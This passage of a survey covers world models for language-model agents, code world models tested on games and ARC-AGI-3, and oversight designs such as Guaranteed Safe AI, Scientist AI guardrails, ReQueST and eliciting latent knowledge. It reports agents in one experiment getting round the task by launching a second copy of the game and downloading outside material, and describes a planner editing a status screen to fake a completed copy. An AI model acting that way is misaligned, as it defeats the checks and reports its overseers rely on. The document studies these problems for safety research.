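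This bias matters more for some sources of training data than for others. In *From Word to World*, GPT-4o chose its actions based on text that the simulator could also read, so it had little private knowledge to distort the records. GPT-4o-mini's odd actions showed that the main weakness of those records was limited coverage. Qwen-AgentWorld also learned from public recordings of people at work, who often knew things that never appeared on the screen. An agent's own trials avoid most of this bias, but they are hard to collect for actions that are risky to try.

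### When the simulator and the policy share weights

A language-model simulator can be separable even if the same network also chooses the actions, as long as the program requests each prediction in a separate run, as in WorldEvolver. An engineer could log WorldEvolver's predictions, compare them with what happened, and send later prediction requests to a different model without changing the agent. The engineer could also delete a mistaken rule from the simulator's memory, since each rule is a line of text.

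Sharing weights still weakens the separation between the agent and its simulator. Retraining the network to correct its predictions would also change how it chooses actions, so correcting the predictions alone requires changing the prompt or the memory, or replacing the simulator. The two roles are also likely to share errors. If the network has learned the misleading 1.8% from administrators' records, it may both propose an unverified deletion and predict that the deletion will go well. Tests against real outcomes would expose the error, but agreement between the agent and its simulator would be poor evidence that a plan is safe. Agreement with a separately trained predictor, like the small network in Hybrid-WM, is better evidence.

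When a policy is trained to forecast, the knowledge behind its forecasts is part of the policy and cannot be replaced separately. The model in *Internalizing the Future*, for example, writes its forecast and its action in one continuous text. A supervisor can still read and score the forecast afterwards, and could even overwrite it to see whether the action changes.

People can at least read the output of a simulator that works in text, whichever weights it uses, but an agent can still bypass the simulator. GPT-5 had a perfect simulator available and did not use it in four out of five episodes, so a supervisor who inspected only the simulated results would not have seen how GPT-5 made most of its decisions.

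## World models that language-model agents write as code

A language model can write some of what it knows about how things work as a program, called an *executable world model*. The program takes a state and an action and computes the next state, and a planner can call it thousands of times before choosing a move. The language model runs only to write or repair the code, whereas WebDreamer runs one for every prediction. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) found that such programs predict between ten thousand and a million times faster than a language model.

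An executable world model is separable, and any programmer can read it. An agent can also test it without taking new actions, through *replay verification*, which runs the model on the agent's past actions and compares the output with what happened.

### Write, replay, repair, plan

FLUX, the game that Alaswad and colleagues invented, is small enough to show the whole cycle. Two players start with the row 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 and take turns doubling or halving one number. Halving rounds down, and a number that reaches zero disappears. The Shrinker wins if only one number remains, and the Amplifier wins if the total exceeds 20. If neither has won after 15 moves, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three numbers remain, and otherwise the Amplifier wins.

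Suppose an agent has to work out these rules by watching. After seeing one doubling and one halving, it might write this:

```python
def next_state(row, i, move):
    row = list(row)
    if move == "double":
        row[i] = row[i] * 2
    else:
        row[i] = round(row[i] / 2)
    return row
```

It then sees a third move and replays all three:

| Row before | Move | Recorded result | Predicted result |
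|---|---|---|---|
| 2 1 3 1 2 | Double the first number | 4 1 3 1 2 | 4 1 3 1 2 |
| 4 1 3 1 2 | Halve the first number | 2 1 3 1 2 | 2 1 3 1 2 |
| 2 1 3 1 2 | Halve the second number | 2 3 1 2 | 2 0 3 1 2 |

The third prediction is wrong because the program leaves a zero where the game removed the number. The agent repairs the last line:

```python
    return [n for n in row if n > 0]
```

Now all three predictions match. The agent could also have passed the test by adding a special case for that exact row and move, but the patch would fail when somebody halved a different 1. Some designers therefore prompt the agent to replace special cases with general rules.

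A planner can now try out sequences of moves in the program, but the program still contains a mistake. Python's `round` turns 0.5 into 0, as the game does, but it turns 1.5 into 2, while the game rounds down to 1. The planner would calculate that removing a 3 takes three halvings, when it takes only two. Replay can't expose the mistake until somebody halves a 3.

In the FLUX study, a language model translated the English rules into the simulator. A reinforcement-learning program practiced there for 30,000 games, then won about 79% of its games against GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have long since surpassed. The language models sometimes kept doubling large numbers when the total was already close to 20, or chose positions that no longer existed. Losing track of the row probably contributed more to their losses than a lack of deep planning did. As the Amplifier,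 they won only 10 to 16% of games against the trained program, whereas a hand-written rule based on looking one move ahead won all 1,000 of its games in that role. Alaswad and colleagues present the study as an illustration and do not claim that world models are better in general.

### From grid worlds to card games

An agent that has never reached its goal has no recorded success for its world model to explain. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) addresses this by requiring the program both to fit the recorded interactions and to be optimistic, meaning that a planner can find some route to a reward in it. The agent tries that route and either succeeds or finds a mismatch between the program's prediction and what happened, which helps it correct the program. On grid worlds and planning tasks, WorldCoder needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning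 and less computation than agents that consult a language model at every step. It could also adapt to a related environment by editing the program.

An agent may have several faulty programs and must decide which to repair. WorldCoder gives each program a probability distribution based on the fraction r of tests it passes. In the version that Dainese and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, this starts as

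Beta(1 + 5r, 1 + 5(1 − r))

The agent draws a random number from each program's distribution and repairs the program with the highest number. The draws average 0.71 for a program that passes 80% of the tests and 0.29 for one that passes 20%. The weaker program still gets the higher number about one time in 25, which is useful if repairs no longer improve the stronger one.

Dainese and colleagues replaced this method with a tree search over programs. At each step, the language model adds lines, corrects a wrong prediction or fixes a crash. They tested it on 18 standard reinforcement-learning environments, with a written description of each and only ten recorded episodes. With GPT-4 Turbo, the programs predicted 91% of outcomes correctly in environments with a fixed list of actions. Planners using these programs scored 0.81, where 0 is random play and 1 is planning with the real environment.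 In environments with continuous actions, mostly simulated physics, accuracy fell to 40% and the planning score to 0.26.

A small number of wrong predictions can ruin a plan. In a simplified monster-fighting game, a program with 71% accuracy gave a planning score of 0.31, and a program with 64% accuracy from the rebuilt WorldCoder did no better than random play. With 50 calls to GPT-4 Turbo, the search produced a perfect program, and the planner scored 1.00. Dainese and colleagues explain that programs often mispredict the end of an episode because the recordings contain few endings. If a program fails to predict a successful ending, the planner cannot plan toward it.

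*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to two-player games with chance and hidden cards. The system, built at Google DeepMind, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a program that simulated a game, given its rules and records of five games played at random. The system turned every recorded move into a test, and Gemini revised the program until the program passed every test or Gemini ran out of attempts. A tree search then used the program to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations per move. To handle dice and shuffled cards, the program treats chance as an extra player whose moves appear in the record, so every other function stays deterministic and testable.

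The program and search beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in all five games with no hidden information and matched or beat it in four of the five others. Both players used the same language model, so the advantage came from how the system used it. Four of the ten games were new, so Gemini could not have memorized their code. In the five games without hidden information, the system also played about as well as a search that used the true rules.

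In card games, the search also needs plausible guesses about the opponent's hand. Gemini wrote a second program that takes what one player has seen and generates a full history that could have led to it. The system tests this program by running that history through the world model and checking that it reproduces what the player saw. This test works even if nobody reveals the hidden cards, and the agents in that setting still matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) makes such a function a standard part of any program for a game with hidden information.

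The exception was gin rummy, whose scoring has several stages. After 500 calls to Gemini, the program still failed more than a fifth of its tests on new games. It beat Gemini anyway, but mainly because Gemini often forfeited by failing to produce a valid move.

### Games without instructions

Most of these systems started from a written description of the environment, but the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 gives none. It has 135 turn-based games, each with several levels. An agent sees only a grid of colored cells and a list of actions, and must discover what the actions do and what the goal is. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs for each level with the number that people needed on their first encounter, so experimenting in the real game can lower the score. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, has made 25 of the games public and keeps the rest for testing.

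In the spring of 2026, the leading models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize studied 160 replays and found that the models often noticed what an action did without forming a correct general rule. In one game, Opus saw that one action rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but never combined them to paint the required picture. In another, it finished the first level in 37 actions with a false theory of what clicking did, then failed the second level because it held on to that theory. Opus tended to commit to a wrong rule, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right one among many others but did not act on it.

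Requiring a program to reproduce every observation should expose such false rules. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) built an agent around this idea using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent writes a Python model of the game, replays the recorded history through the model, simplifies the code, and then plans its actions. A helper program carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the game departs from the model's prediction. With GPT-5.5, the agent scored 58.12% on the public games and completed 15 of them.

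Some agents in earlier versions of the experiment found ways to avoid modeling the game. One apparently started a second copy of the real game, where it could try moves that didn't count. Another appears to have downloaded outside material about the game. Simpler agents with fewer constraints were more likely to do this. Rodionov blocked these workarounds and discarded the affected results.

### Four agents, from notes to verified code

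The first agent combined several mechanisms, so its score did not show which of them helped. In July 2026, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions, each with one more requirement than the one before:

- **Text.** The agent keeps a written description of how the game works.
- **Executable.** It must also maintain a program that models the game, and code for planning with it.
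- **Simplified.** It also receives regular prompts to replace special cases with shared rules.
- **Verified.** It also receives a fixed layout for the program and ready-made checking tools, with instructions to reproduce every recorded observation exactly.

The main checking tool rebuilds the start of each attempt, applies the recorded actions and compares the predicted picture with the real one, cell by cell. If the agent can't explain some visual detail, it can patch the predicted picture by hand, but the tool then issues a warning. A second tool checks that the planner's solutions to completed levels succeed inside the model. The agent decides whether to run these tools, and its actions don't have to follow from the model's predictions.

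Each version played the 25 public games once with each of two models, gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.5, at two settings for how much the model reasons. The average scores, out of 100, were:

| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Executable | Simplified | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| gpt-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| gpt-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
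| gpt-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

Requiring a program lowered the score in three of the four settings, including both settings that used gpt-5.5. Rodionov suggests that writing an unconstrained simulator took effort away from solving the game. Prompts to simplify raised the executable agent's score in all but the weakest setting, where repeated rewriting may have damaged a model that the agent barely understood.

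The verified agent came first every time. If the four versions were equally good, this would happen by chance in only 1 of 256 such experiments, so its advantage is probably real. But the advantage can't be attributed to replay alone, because this agent also received the fixed layout and the tools. It also used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the text agent, weighted by price.

The size of the benefit is much less certain. With gpt-5.5 at xhigh, the verified agent did better than the text agent on ten games, worse on ten and equally well on five. In one game, the verified agent settled on a wrong idea and scored 4.76, while the text agent scored 90.56. That game alone shifted the average by 3.4 points, more than the difference between the two agents' averages.

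Like the other three versions, the text agent could run Python, so it could write short programs when they were useful and discard them afterwards. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent should have to maintain an executable model, but it can't show how well an agent would do without code.

Rodionov then ran the text and verified agents with a newer model, gpt-5.6-sol, and improved supporting software:

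| Agent and reasoning effort | Score | Unsolved levels, of 183 | Actions | Millions of weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, xhigh | 92.34 | 5 | – | 32.32 |
| Verified, xhigh | 98.97 | 0 | 8,347 | 90.75 |
| Text, max | 95.97 | 0 | 10,111 | 30.60 |
| Verified, max | 98.77 | 0 | 7,758 | 103.49 |

At the highest setting, the text agent finished all the levels with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline of 17,135. Rodionov concludes that none of the three added mechanisms was necessary, at least for this model on these games. Both gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.6-sol came out after the public games, so their training data may have included material about the games. The agents were not told which benchmark they were playing, but they might have recognized a game from its appearance.

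### Guesses that are too vague to program

Text may do well partly because an agent's early ideas are too vague to turn into code. An agent can write "the color may matter here" in its notes before it knows what the color does, which a program would have to specify. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes an agent that keeps both notes and a program. In a test on one difficult game, an agent without lasting notes needed more actions, more rewriting and more tokens in the early stages than one with them.

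OPINE-World also keeps count of what each action has done to each type of object. The games are deterministic, so if the same action sometimes has different effects, the agent must be overlooking some difference between the situations. Suppose "move right" has worked six times and failed twice, and both failures happened next to a wall. The agent splits the record into two cases and gives each a priority for further testing:

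priority = 1 − (count of the most common result) / (1 + number of trials)

Moving into open space gets 1 − 6/7 = 0.14, and moving into a wall gets 1 − 2/3 = 0.33, so the agent has more reason to test walls again.

With this system, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.4% on the public games, compared with 1.5% on its own. When the researchers removed the counts, the score fell to 58.2% and the number of completed games fell from 20 to 12. Without the counts, the agent often repeated familiar actions and never discovered a rule it needed. Replay verification can't prevent this failure, because a program may fit everything the agent has seen even when the agent has seen too little.

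### Models that build their own

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did much of this without special instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its results on non-public games. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in the other setup, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. In that setup, at its highest reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

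Astra wrote its notes in its own compact notation for objects, rules and plans. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists a sequence of changes to two colored mechanisms. ARC Prize describes such notes as symbolic world models, but only some of them meet the definition used here. A note of which button rotates a part qualifies because it predicts the effect of an action. A note of the player's position is a state representation, and a list of moves is a plan.

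In a third setup, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote programs to read the board, model the game and search for solutions. For a maze with guards, it began with a navigation program, added the rules of combat, modeled the guards' patrols and wrote another program to check its predictions against what it saw. Astra had in effect recreated the cycle of modeling and checking that earlier developers had to prescribe.

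Other leading models have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 list GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These are presumably scores with reasoning preserved, since the same list has GPT-6 at 99.95%. Smaller models still score far lower, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%.

### Do better models need the program less?

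The scores give some support to the idea that executable models matter less as language models improve. The verified agent beat the text agent by 13.1 points with gpt-5.4 at xhigh but by only 2.8 with gpt-5.6-sol at max. Raising the newer model's reasoning effort from xhigh to max improved the text agent's score by 3.6 points and used slightly fewer tokens, whereas verification nearly tripled the cost.

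But the trend is not steady. The lead was only 5 points in the weakest setting and 6.6 with gpt-5.6-sol at xhigh. Scores close to 100 also leave little room for a lead. Verification recovered 8% of the points that the text agent missed with gpt-5.5 at xhigh and 87% with gpt-5.6-sol at xhigh, so by that measure it became more useful. Each setting was run only once, which is too few for either calculation to settle the question.

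The setup around the model seems to matter more than whether the model has to maintain a program. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% under ARC Prize's standard conditions, while Rodionov's text agent, using the same model, scored 58.85 at its lower setting. Some of that gap exists because the public games are easier, but most of it probably comes from files that persist, a continuous conversation and the ability to run code. Astra's score rose by 37 points when it could keep its reasoning.

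Good language models, then, no longer need instructions to build an explicit world model. Astra still built one when it had the tools. Whether an agent produces a program that other people can run now depends largely on its setup and its own choices. Astra's best result relied on reasoning that ARC Prize could not see.

### Beyond small worlds with fixed rules

The worlds in these experiments are unusually easy to model in code. ARC Prize notes that its games are deterministic, with closed-ended rules and goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. The difficulties with simulated physics and gin rummy suggest that programs become unreliable when the dynamics are continuous or the rules have many interacting stages. Newer models write much better code than GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, so those failures may not last. Dainese and colleagues suggest letting the program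 call an existing physics simulator instead of implementing the equations itself.

Chance is a harder problem. The database agent could write the transition table from the first section as a program, and replay would quickly expose a wrong rule about permissions or row counts. But no single copy can disprove the 0.05 chance of an incomplete copy. Suppose the records show 40 complete copies in a row. A 5% risk would produce such a run 13% of the time, so the records can't rule out 5%, and they fit a risk of 2% or zero even better. Lehrach and colleagues avoided the problem by recording every dice roll and using known odds. The database agent can't do the same, because nobody records the event that makes a copy fail or knows its odds in advance.

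Developers have begun to apply executable models to ordinary software. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes AutoWebWorld, which represents websites as a fixed set of states with exact rules for moving between them. It also describes CLI-Gym, which damages a working command-line system to create tasks for agents. An agent on somebody else's website would still have to discover the rules, and the owner could change them at any time. Dainese and colleagues propose dividing a program into small functions so that an agent can rewrite only the part affected by a change.

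Some scenes are also too detailed to describe in code. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent keeps the rules and current state of a visual world in a persistent program, and a learned video model turns that state into realistic pictures. A person could inspect the rules in the code, but details that exist only in the pictures would be as hard to check as in any other video model.

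## Overseeing an agent through a separate world model

People who supervise an agent can use its world model too, provided the model is separate from the policy. The database agent's transition table is the simplest case.

### What separation allows

A supervisor can check the table against records without running the agent or deleting anything. For example, if records show that 12 of the last 240 copies were incomplete, the entry of 0.0015 for an unverified deletion is wrong, because at that rate only 0.36 incomplete copies would be expected. Confirming that a risk is small takes far more data. To show with 95% confidence that the risk after verification is at most 0.001, the supervisor would need about 3,000 recorded deletions without a loss.

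The supervisor can also read a plan's expected results before the agent carries it out. With the correct table, the rollout for immediate deletion ends in "data lost" with probability 0.05, and the supervisor can stop the plan. The supervisor can also read the rollouts the planner rejected, to see the predicted results of the alternatives.

A company that decides its data is more valuable can raise the loss from 1,000 to 10,000 without changing any of the probabilities or the evidence behind them. This works only if the model predicts the outcomes the new objective depends on. The table has no entry for downtime, so someone who wants to limit downtime must first extend the model to predict it.

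Separation also helps after a mistake. Suppose an agent deletes an original without verifying the copy. It may have wrongly put the risk of a faulty copy at 0.0015, or it may have put the risk correctly at 0.05 but the loss at only 10, which undervalues the data. The command is the same in both cases, but better records of copying failures would correct only the first error. With a separate model and objective, the supervisor can look up both numbers and see which one to fix.

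### Guaranteed Safe AI

One ambitious proposal would turn such checks into proofs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described a family of designs with three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing how far the system meets the specification according to the world model.

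They consider testing insufficient for dangerous systems because testers can miss failures. Users got around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation.

For the database agent, the specification might allow a probability of data loss of at most 0.002 per migration. The verifier would reject immediate deletion (0.05) and accept deletion after a check (0.001). Engineers who can't agree on exact figures can enter ranges, and the verifier must then use the worst value in each. If the range for a verified copy ran from 0.0005 to 0.003, the verifier would reject even deletion after a check, and the engineers would need a better check or more data.

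The agent that proposes the plan can be any system, including a language model that nobody understands, because the verifier examines only what the plan would do. The verifier therefore doesn't have to use the same world model as the agent, which may not use one.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
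| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

Dreamer 4's frame predictor would be at level 1. Programs written by language models could reach level 2 or 3, and possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build a symbolic version of their learned model as they go, so that a verifier can analyze it.

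Critics can object that the world is too complicated to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.00001 and 1,000 steps, this is 99%. With ε = 0.001 it is 37%, and the proof gives little assurance. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, that would show that accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because the accurate model might exist only in that AI's weights, where the verifier could not use it. Their best reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets people examine those assumptions.

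Human behavior is especially hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the things a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. The model stays readable, but a long list rules out many useful plans. For example, if the list includes a coworker adding records to the original database after the check, the verifier must reject every deletion unless the agent first locks the database.

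### Safeguarded AI changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a program that began as an attempt to put these ideas into practice. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

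Both parts of the plan have changed. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition for teams to develop specialized AI systems for the program. Dalrymple, then the program's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised program thesis of May 2026, says that £18 million moved from machine learning to mathematical tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program now aims to let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified software, hardware designs and scientific models, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027.

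ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems. Its program page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, says that the program had relied on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, and that this had proved wrong. Existing projects, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue to their scheduled end.

Software is a promising place to start because code exactly describes much of its own behavior. Formal verification has also worked in software before. As Ammann notes, an American military research program built formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, that withstood sustained attacks on real systems such as a crewed helicopter. But the shift to software leaves the original idea largely untested, because a proof that a firewall has no exploitable flaw does not show that anyone can write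 a world model good enough to judge what an agent does in an office.

### Scientist AI, a predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, wants to build a powerful world model that has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced this design as Scientist AI. One component generates theories that explain the available observations, and another answers questions using those theories. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at Bengio's nonprofit LawZero explain in *The Scientist AI* (2026) that agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act. They want to pursue intelligence while limiting the other two.

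*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed version. The paper's Predictor estimates the probability that a statement y is true given a context x. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a set of initial assumptions and all the data. When x includes an action and y describes a result, the Predictor acts as a world model.

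Two features of the training are meant to keep the Predictor honest. Before training, software rewrites ordinary text as a record of who claimed what. "Verification is unnecessary" becomes "an administrator wrote that verification is unnecessary", which is true even if the administrator was wrong. During training, the Predictor must then evaluate the claim's truth as one possible explanation for why somebody wrote it. Users can later ask whether a claim is true instead of what people would say about it.

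The other feature is that the Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and nobody rewards it for what happens after people use its predictions. With such a reward, it might learn to understate a risk in order to get an action approved. Bengio and colleagues call training without this feedback *consequence-invariant*.

An agent can use the Predictor as a guardrail. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes deploying a software patch, and the Predictor forecasts the consequences. Let p be the predicted probability of harm if the agent acts, and p₀ the probability if it does nothing. The guardrail blocks the action if

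ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] > α

where α is a threshold that people set. Suppose the database has a 0.0001 chance of being lost even if the agent does nothing. Immediate deletion, with p = 0.05, scores 6.3, and deletion after verification, with p = 0.001, scores 2.3. A threshold of 3 would block the first plan and allow the second.

Could training still produce a Predictor that secretly steers people towards harm? Bengio and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the probability is at most

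C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with similar training losses, before training favors any of them. C is the most that training could multiply that share by. If R were 10⁻¹² and C were a million, the share after training would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compared this to winning at Go by luck. If 1% of the available moves are good and a player needs 100 good moves, random play succeeds with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰.

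The Go comparison depends on errors being independent, but a single false belief can produce the same underestimate in thousands of predictions without any coordination. A Predictor that learned the misleading 1.8% risk from administrators' records would apply it to every database. The theorem by Bengio and colleagues addresses hidden goals. Their guarantee doesn't cover misuse, attacks through malicious queries, or honest mistakes like this one, so the database's owner still has to worry about them.

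*AI and World Models* (2026) objects that general proofs about Scientist AI are impossible if it is built from neural networks, because neural networks have no tractable theory. Bengio and colleagues have now given such a proof, but it depends on conditions that someone would still have to establish for a real network. They have also specified what the rewriting software must achieve, but have not given a finished algorithm. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, Bengio believes the Predictor can be extended into a capable agent that keeps its safety guarantees, while critics argue that the approach may arrive too late to matter.

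### ReQueST: asking people about imagined behavior

A guardrail needs a definition of harm, and people often recognize a bad outcome more easily than they can define one. ReQueST uses a world model to show them possible outcomes before an agent acts. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. It works as follows:

1. A network learns a world model from recorded experience.
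2. A search procedure uses the model to generate imagined sequences of behavior that would be informative to ask about.
3. A person labels the states in each sequence, for example as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The program trains several reward models on the labels and returns to step 2.
5. When the reward models are good enough, a planner uses them with the world model to choose real actions.

The search in step 2 looks for the sequence τ that maximizes

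J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is the probability of the sequence according to the world model, J(τ) measures how informative a label would be, and λ sets the balance between the two. If λ is too small, people have to judge scenes that could never happen. J can favor sequences for which the reward models predict different rewards, or sequences unlike any that people have labeled. It can also favor sequences with the highest predicted reward, which exposes plans that score well for the wrong reasons. If the database agent's reward models gave too much reward for free disk space, this search would produce an imagined sequence in which the agent deletes everything, and a person could label it unsafe without any real data being deleted.

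Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a navigation task and a car-racing game, using programs in place of people. The method learned to recognize unsafe states and corrected faulty reward models before the agent was deployed. Later, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used human contractors. The agent showed about a tenth as much unsafe behavior as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

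The method works poorly for kinds of accidents that are absent from the world model's training data. A model trained only on successful migrations may be unable to simulate a failed one, so nobody will be asked to judge that outcome.

### Harms that the model leaves out

Guaranteed Safe AI, Scientist AI and ReQueST each need a world model that covers the relevant harms. People must also be able to connect the model's predictions to outcomes they care about, and the agent must not be able to bypass those predictions when it acts.

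Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, the world model must include every possible effect that matters to the specification, and should err on the side of including too much. Such coverage is hard to confirm. Suppose the company's payroll software still reads the old database. The transition table has no entry for payroll, so even if every number in it is correct and the verifier proves the deletion safe, payroll will fail once the database is deleted.

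A value-equivalent model like MuZero's can have such gaps because it only needs to predict what is relevant to reward. Other gaps arise while the agent is running. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose internal state loses track of an obstacle when it is hidden from view. The model then predicts a clear path and the planner takes it, and a supervisor who inspected the plan would also see a clear path.

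Comparing predictions with new observations can reveal a gap after something unexpected happens. Ammann's thesis includes this kind of run-time monitoring. It would help in the robot example if the obstacle came back into view in time, but not in the payroll example, because the first unexpected observation would come after the deletion.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model can also represent a harm in a form that nobody can read. In a 2021 report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) called this the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). The report describes the main difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a person's.

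In ARC's example, quoted in GreaterWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a network predicts what cameras will show, and a planner looks for actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The network's hidden state may contain the information that the cameras are showing a false picture, but the predicted footage looks fine.

The database version involves a status screen. A planner that searches for a screen reading "copy complete" might find a plan that edits the screen's software. To detect this, engineers could train another network, a *reporter*, to read the world model's hidden state and answer the question "Is the copy complete?" *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains ARC's distinction between two reporters that training might produce. A *direct translator* reports what the hidden state represents, while a *human simulator* reports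 what a person would conclude from the visible evidence:

| Copy | Status screen | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | "Complete" | Yes | Yes |
| Incomplete | "Failed" | No | No |
| Incomplete, with the screen's software altered | "Complete" | No | Yes |

People can label the first two cases correctly, but both reporters give the same answers there. In the third case, anyone who trusts the screen will label the copy complete, so training would reward the human simulator.

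ARC offered prizes for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* discusses several proposals that would reward reporters whose answers vary more with the hidden state. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses the hidden state as a source of random numbers to pick a possible world that fits what a person can see, then answers as if that world were real. Its answers vary, but they contain nothing that a person could not have guessed. If a human simulator is simpler and faster than a direct translator, so is this version of it, and a preference for simple reporters would not remove it.

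There is some evidence that networks hold knowledge worth eliciting. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites experiments in which probes found directions in a network's activations that correspond to whether a statement is true, without labels for what the network believed. It proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling the model which evaluator is judging it, and then asking for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. The model would have to extrapolate, because nobody could provide an ideal evaluator during training.

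Bengio settles for a weaker goal. He expects that, with enough data and computation, the Predictor's answers may leave out some of its knowledge but will be right when it is highly confident. For uncertain events, people can ask about the probability, such as whether the risk of data loss is below 0.002. If the answer is "unknown", the agent should not act. This rule is sensible for a guardrail, which doesn't need an answer to every question, but it makes the agent useless wherever the Predictor is often unsure.

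Scientist AI must also express its reasoning as statements in ordinary language, and it checks each statement's probability against the others. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem, because a network could hold beliefs that never appear in such statements. Bengio adds that the meaning of the statements might drift during training, and he suggests tests that compare them with how an ordinary language model uses the same words.

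### Splitting a model into modules, or extracting one

A large model may be easier to read in pieces. In *From monoliths to modules*, Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025) study when a world model can be divided into smaller ones without losing predictive power. They represent a world model as a *transducer*, a device that takes an input, updates its memory and produces an output:

T = P(output y, next memory r′ | input x, memory r)

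In the simplest example, an agent moves on a grid. One module tracks its horizontal position and responds only to "left" and "right". Another tracks its vertical position. On a 100 by 100 grid, a single model needs 10,000 states, while the two modules need 100 each. A person can also tell what each module does, and test or replace one without changing the other.

It is harder to find such a division in a model that was not built with one. Boyd and colleagues developed measures that detect when a proposed module would need information about future inputs, which no real mechanism could have. Engineers can use these measures to work out which parts feed into which, in some cases from observed signals alone. But the method covers only systems whose outputs never influence their later inputs, which excludes an agent that chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. Also, a module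 that predicts well may still track something that people have no name for.

If the agent has no separate model, a verifier could use a table extracted from the agent's choices by the method of Richens and colleagues. But the table would contain the agent's mistakes, so a plan based on a false belief might look safe to the verifier for the same reason it looked safe to the agent.

### Testing predictive guardrails

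Even a readable world model that covers every relevant harm offers no protection if the agent can ignore it. Policies like Dreamer 4's are designed to act without using the model's predictions, and Wang and colleagues note that such policies can keep biases learned from the model.

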